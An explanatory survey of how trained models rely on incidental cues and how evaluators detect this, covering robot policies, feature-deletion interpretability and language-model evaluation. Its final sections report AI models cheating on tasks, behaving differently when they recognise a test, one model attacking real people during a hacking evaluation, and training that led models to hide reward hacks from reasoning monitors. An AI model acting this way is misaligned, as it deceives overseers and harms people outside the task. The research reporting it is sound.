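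Clearing the context can work if the model chooses its tokens with some randomness. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this on 378 programming tasks with up to eight retries each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks when each retry started from the original prompt, but 68.8% when the prompt also included its last failed program. Adding the test results to that prompt made no difference. Across three model sizes, 33–68% of retries produced a nearly identical program when the prompt included the failed one, compared with 2–14% when they started from the original prompt.

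At 7 billion parameters, showing the model its failed program no longer significantly reduced success. The larger model still copied its previous program about as closely, but that program was usually a better starting point. In a second family of models, Verma found the same relationship between the quality of the first attempt and how much copying it reduced success.

### Larger and current models

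No published test seems to have separated copying from meaning in a model with more than 1.7 billion parameters. In SmolLM2, the only family tested at several sizes, the copying part shrank as the models grew, while the meaning part hardly changed. A line fitted to the copying part in all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate.

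Related experiments suggest that larger models still copy their mistakes, although reasoning before answering can help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected. The models weren't told that the earlier totals were wrong, so the experiment tests copying rather than how models respond to feedback.

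*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a problem and had them check it before solving the problem themselves. Reasoning did not fully protect the models from being misled. Across four sets of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy fell from 51% to 18%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. Cheng and colleagues also told some models outright that the draft was wrong, but only models whose weights are public. These models generally still did worse than with no draft, and their answers to an arithmetic puzzle were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers given without it.

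Some larger agents do get stuck on the same call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeated an identical tool call within a task. On one set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash did so in 45.5% of tasks and GPT-5-mini in 39.5%, but GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B did so in less than 1%. When the agents planned all their steps in advance and replanned only after a failure, the rates for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini fell to about 6%. The agents still had the failed calls in their context when they replanned, so having a failed call in context cannot fully explain the repetition.

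A correction that includes an argument can still work when the model's wrong answer stays in its context. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received its own wrong answer followed by a note with the right one. It corrected itself 23.3% of the time when the note gave no reason and 71.4% of the time when the note explained why. Explanations also made wrong notes more persuasive. The model abandoned 20.5% of its correct answers when a wrong note included an explanation, compared with 1.9% when it didn't.

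## Checking which features a trained model relies on

An engineer who has added crossed demonstrations to a robot's training data, or an inoculating instruction to a language model's, still has to check whether it worked. Testing on held-out recordings can't show this, since the policy that followed the brake light matched the driver's actions in 99.7% of the images. She needs a test in which the intended and incidental features call for different actions, or a way to examine the model's internals to see what its output depends on.

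### Success rate and shortcut rate

Gerigk and colleagues report two figures for each crossed test. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task in its instructions. The shortcut rate is the share in which it attempts the task that the misleading cue suggests. No trial counts as both, and in the remaining trials the robot fails in some other way.

One of their simulated tasks shows why measuring only success is misleading. A two-armed robot had to place a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right, using the arm on that side. In the 400 training demonstrations, the background was always brown when the cube went left and white when it went right. The crossed test swapped the backgrounds.

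| Model | Success, familiar backgrounds | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older image-and-text model | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Both models had high success rates with familiar backgrounds and very low ones with swapped backgrounds. When the backgrounds were swapped, the second model always used the arm that the background suggested, while the first never did. The first apparently picked the right task but failed to carry it out.

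A policy that depends on the cue can still have a shortcut rate of zero, because the rate is also zero when the robot fails in other ways, such as by never moving. SmolVLA had seen both tasks and both backgrounds, and changing only the pairing cut its success from 98% to 5%, so its movements must have depended on the background in some way.

The number of trials matters too. Gerigk and colleagues ran 40 crossed trials per model on a real robot. A robot that takes the shortcut 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of never taking it in 40 trials.

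If several cues change together, a crossed test can show that the robot relies on at least one of them, but not which. In the real-robot experiment, the version with the older image-and-text model took the shortcut in 17.5% of crossed trials when only the cup's colour was correlated with the side in training, and in all of them when a towel in the background was correlated with it too. Finding out whether the towel was enough by itself would require a test with a purple cup on a bare table. Two tasks, two cup colours and a towel that is present or absent make eight combinations, and training covered only two of them.

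### Edits that should change the action and edits that shouldn't

Robot trials are slow, so Liu and colleagues developed GroundFscore, a score that needs only the policy's planned movements. They edit a recorded moment in two ways. A "null" edit, such as pasting in an object away from the gripper's path or rephrasing the instruction, should not change the planned movement. A "causal" edit, such as naming a different object, should change it by a known amount Δa*, which they calculate by comparing two expert recordings that start from the same state.

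R is the average change in the planned movement after null edits, as a fraction of the size of the correct movement. S is the average share of the required change that the policy makes after causal edits:

S = (planned movement after edit − planned movement before) · Δa* / ‖Δa*‖²

The score combines them so that it is high only if the policy stays put when it should and moves when it should:

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

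Suppose that pasting in a spoon shifts the planned movement by 20% of its proper size, so R is 0.2. When the target moves 10 cm left, the plan shifts only 6 cm left, so S is 0.6. The score is 0.96/1.4, or about 0.69. A policy that doesn't use its camera input has an R of 0, but its S and its score are also 0.

Liu and colleagues calculated the score for 36 trained policies and compared it with how often each policy failed on the real robot by relying on a shortcut. Higher scores were associated with fewer of these failures, with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.31 for task success. The correlation for 1 − R alone was 0.44, and this measure ranked the policy without a wrist camera above ordinary fine-tuning, although that policy often couldn't find the right object.

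Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised success from 30% to 48%, but the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25. The policy got better at the task while relying on almost the same cues. All 36 policies used the same model on one kind of task, so the correlation may be weaker for other models or tasks.

### Working out what the person was trying to do

The tests so far check one cue at a time. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how much of a demonstration a robot has to disregard. The robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task in its own scene. The video is its only description of the task, except that models that work from written instructions get a detailed caption. Nobody tells the robot how much its scene differs from the one in the video.

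There are four levels. In one example, the person makes tea by steeping a tea bag.

| Level | Objects in the robot's scene | Example | What the robot can still copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same, in the same places | The tea bag is on the right, as in the video | The movement |
| L1 | The same, moved | The tea bag is in front | The final state of the objects |
| L2 | Different ones of the same kind | There are loose tea leaves | The task |
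| L3 | Ones of another kind | There is matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose |

Each level makes another part of the demonstration incidental. At L1 the path of the hand no longer matters, at L2 the look and shape of the object don't either, and at L3 the robot can no longer use the demonstrated object or copy the way the person used it.

Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings and used them to train nine models in 15 versions. They tested the models on five tasks from the training set, such as hanging a mug on a rack, and on five simpler new tasks, such as pouring. In simulation, the best model succeeded 81% of the time on familiar tasks, but none got above 13% on new ones. They tested only four models on real robots. Of these, XSkill, which learns a common representation of human and robot skills, did best on new tasks, succeeding 29%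 of the time.

Ten robot demonstrations of each new task made a large difference. The table shows success in simulation for five of the versions.

| Model | No demonstrations of the new task | Ten, without pretraining on the paired recordings | Ten, after that pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| XSkill | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| ACT | 2% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5 | 9% | 80% | 85% |
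| RDT-1B | 7% | 35% | 21% |

Pretraining on the paired recordings helped 12 of the 15 versions. But ACT, a comparatively simple policy, reached 76% from the ten robot demonstrations alone, so those demonstrations already contained most of the information needed for the task. It is therefore doubtful that the models were now inferring the person's purpose from the video. A crossed test would settle this by showing the robot videos of two different tasks in the same scene and checking whether it switches tasks.

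Zhou and colleagues then compared the levels on real robots, using models that had received both the pretraining and the ten demonstrations. People who did not know the level watched each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
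| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

The paper says performance "collapses" at the last level, L3. About two thirds of the drop in the average from L2 to L3 comes from XSkill. The other three policies fall from 33% to 29% on average, which could be chance, since each figure in the table is based on about 75 attempts. XSkill, the best policy at the lower levels, evidently relied on the kind of object in the video. The others may have relied on it less, or they may have failed so often for other reasons that the change didn't show. Each task also had only one replacement object per level, so an awkward choice could have lowered the L3 figures.

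### Measuring a cue's pull inside the network

A robot's behaviour shows that it followed the wrong cue, but not where in the network that cue became dominant. Gerigk and colleagues tried to measure this directly. They averaged the activations in the last layer the model uses to produce movement and called the result h.

Take the robot from an earlier experiment that learned to fetch a tissue bag in images from the left camera and a snack bag in images from the right. Let c_task be the average h when the instruction is "snack bag" and the image comes from the right, and c_cue the average h when it is "tissue bag" and the image comes from the left. Now give the model a left-camera image with the instruction to fetch the snack bag. The action margin is

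m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose the two averages are 10 apart, and the new h is 8 from c_task and 4 from c_cue. The margin is (8 − 4)/10, or 0.4. Because it is positive, the model is closer to fetching the tissue bag, the action the camera angle suggests. If the distances were reversed, the margin would be −0.4 and the model would be closer to following the instruction.

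Gerigk and colleagues calculated the margin for seven models at three differences in camera angle. The margin and the shortcut rate ranked these 21 combinations similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Without ties, this would mean that the two measures put about 92% of the 210 possible pairs of combinations in the same order. The combinations are not independent, because they all use the same two tasks and several of the models share parts.

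The margin needs no robot trials or new images because it only swaps the instructions on existing images, so it can't separate one visual cue from another. Everything in the image comes from the other task, including the lighting and any clutter, so the engineer has to make sure the two sets of images differ only in the cue she cares about.

Attention knockout is used to find which inputs pull the model towards the shortcut. Attention lets one part of the network draw on others, giving each a weight. The knockout sets the weights of one source, such as the image, to zero in a single layer and rescales the others to add up to 1. If the image had a weight of 0.5, the instruction 0.3 and the robot's own position 0.2, removing the image would leave the other two with 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers then measure how the margin changes. A fall from 0.4 to −0.1 without the image means the image was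 pulling the model towards the shortcut, while a rise to 0.6 without the instruction means the instruction was counteracting that pull.

This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. The rescaling complicates it a little, because removing one source also strengthens the others. In SmolVLA, the image pushed the model towards the shortcut early on, and the instruction largely reversed this. In the models that took the shortcut most, the instruction's correction was weak or even pushed them further towards the shortcut.

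A third measure, language share, compares how far the instruction and the image each move h along the line between the two trained tasks. If switching the instruction moves it by 3 and switching the image moves it by 9, the language share is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Language share rose sharply when Gerigk and colleagues used task scrubbing. It also went above 90% in every model when they instead penalised attention to the image, but π0 still took the shortcut in most crossed trials, so a high language share does not show that a model has stopped using the shortcut. The measure uses only the first image of each recording, so it may miss a cue that takes over later in the movement.

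### Deleting the features that a person judges irrelevant

All these measures require the engineer to suspect a cue first. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a person look through the features a language model uses and delete the ones that shouldn't matter.

The numbers inside a language model are hard to read, because each usually takes part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for this purpose, rewrites a list of these numbers x as a sum of features:

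x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in x, but only a few are active at a time, so a person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

The next step is to find the features that affect the output. The effect of a feature is the change in some measure m, such as the model's loss, when one sets the feature to zero:

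effect = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x)

Trying this for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activity, deleting the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. The features with the largest effects and the connections between them make up a circuit.

To test the method, the researchers trained a classifier, using the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers read through them and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They call this procedure SHIFT.

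The table shows how the classifiers did on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50% for a classifier that ignores gender. The last column gives each classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
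| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After deleting 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses. It was retrained on the same misleading examples as before, but it could no longer rely on the gender features because they had been removed. Deleting single neurons worked much less well, even when the balanced data was used to choose which ones to delete.

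This result is impressive, but the case was favourable. Gender is easy to recognise in a list of features, and Marks and colleagues knew it might appear because they had built the correlation themselves. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards. The autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, and that part could contain a misleading cue.

Part of the work can be automated. Marks and colleagues also used a program to group similar pieces of text and produce thousands of circuits, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that such automation will reveal the logic of complex models without constant human supervision. Deciding which features are incidental is harder to automate, because it depends on what the classifier is for. A historian studying how biographies describe women might want to keep the 55 features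 that Marks and colleagues deleted.

### Two classifiers that agree on every available input

Marks and colleagues could check their work against balanced data. Without such data, an evaluator might have only biographies of male professors and female nurses. A classifier that relies on profession and one that relies on gender would then give the same answer for every biography. More biographies of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the red cup that always stood on the left. To tell the classifiers apart, the evaluator would have to examine how they reach their answers.

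Marks and colleagues think something similar could happen with advanced language models trained on human ratings. On questions the raters can check, a model that gives correct answers and a model that gives answers the raters approve of get the same reward. The two models may give different answers to harder questions, but nobody has the correct answers needed to build a crossed test for those.

SHIFT can be used in this situation because it needs no crossed examples, but without them there is no way to check whether it worked. If somebody kept a feature that seemed to be about hospitals but actually responded to women's names, the available biographies wouldn't reveal the mistake. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside a model will convince people only if behaviour at least partly supports it, for example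 if suspicious internal reasoning also predicts what the model does.

Editing the classifiers can provide some behavioural evidence of this kind. If the evaluator correctly identifies the gender features and deletes them from both classifiers, the one that relies on gender should start making mistakes on the biographies she already has, while the other should perform about as well as before.

A complete explanation of each classifier would show which features it relies on, but even very small networks are hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as challenging test cases for explaining networks in full. Pythia-70M has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

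### Cues that nobody thought to test

A crossed test covers only the features its designers chose to cross. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0 seemed to follow instructions until the experimenters swapped the objects' positions.

Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since ten cues with two values each make 1,024 combinations for every task. Changing one cue at a time takes only ten tests, but it would miss a policy that follows either of two cues and fails only when both are misleading.

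### Models that can tell they are being tested

Language models add a difficulty that the robots didn't have, because they can notice the small differences that usually exist between a test and real use. These signs of a test are another incidental feature, since a model should act the same whether or not they are present. This feature is hard to vary independently of the others because anything an evaluator sets up is in fact a test.

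One way round this is to change what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one line in one task, chosen because it seemed the most likely to have an effect. Still, a drop that large means that a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task with exploitable flaws, which wasn't built as a trap.

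Anthropic has also looked for test recognition inside its models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these scores don't show whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The experiment with the added line measures that effect, but only for one task.

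A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

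### Feedback that hides the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives evaluators another place to look for a misleading cue. This record is incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) notes. Developers still often depend on it when they have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

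Training can make the record worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

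- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

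Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The penalty applied to both cheating and writing about cheating, so the model could reduce it by cheating as before and only giving up writing about it.
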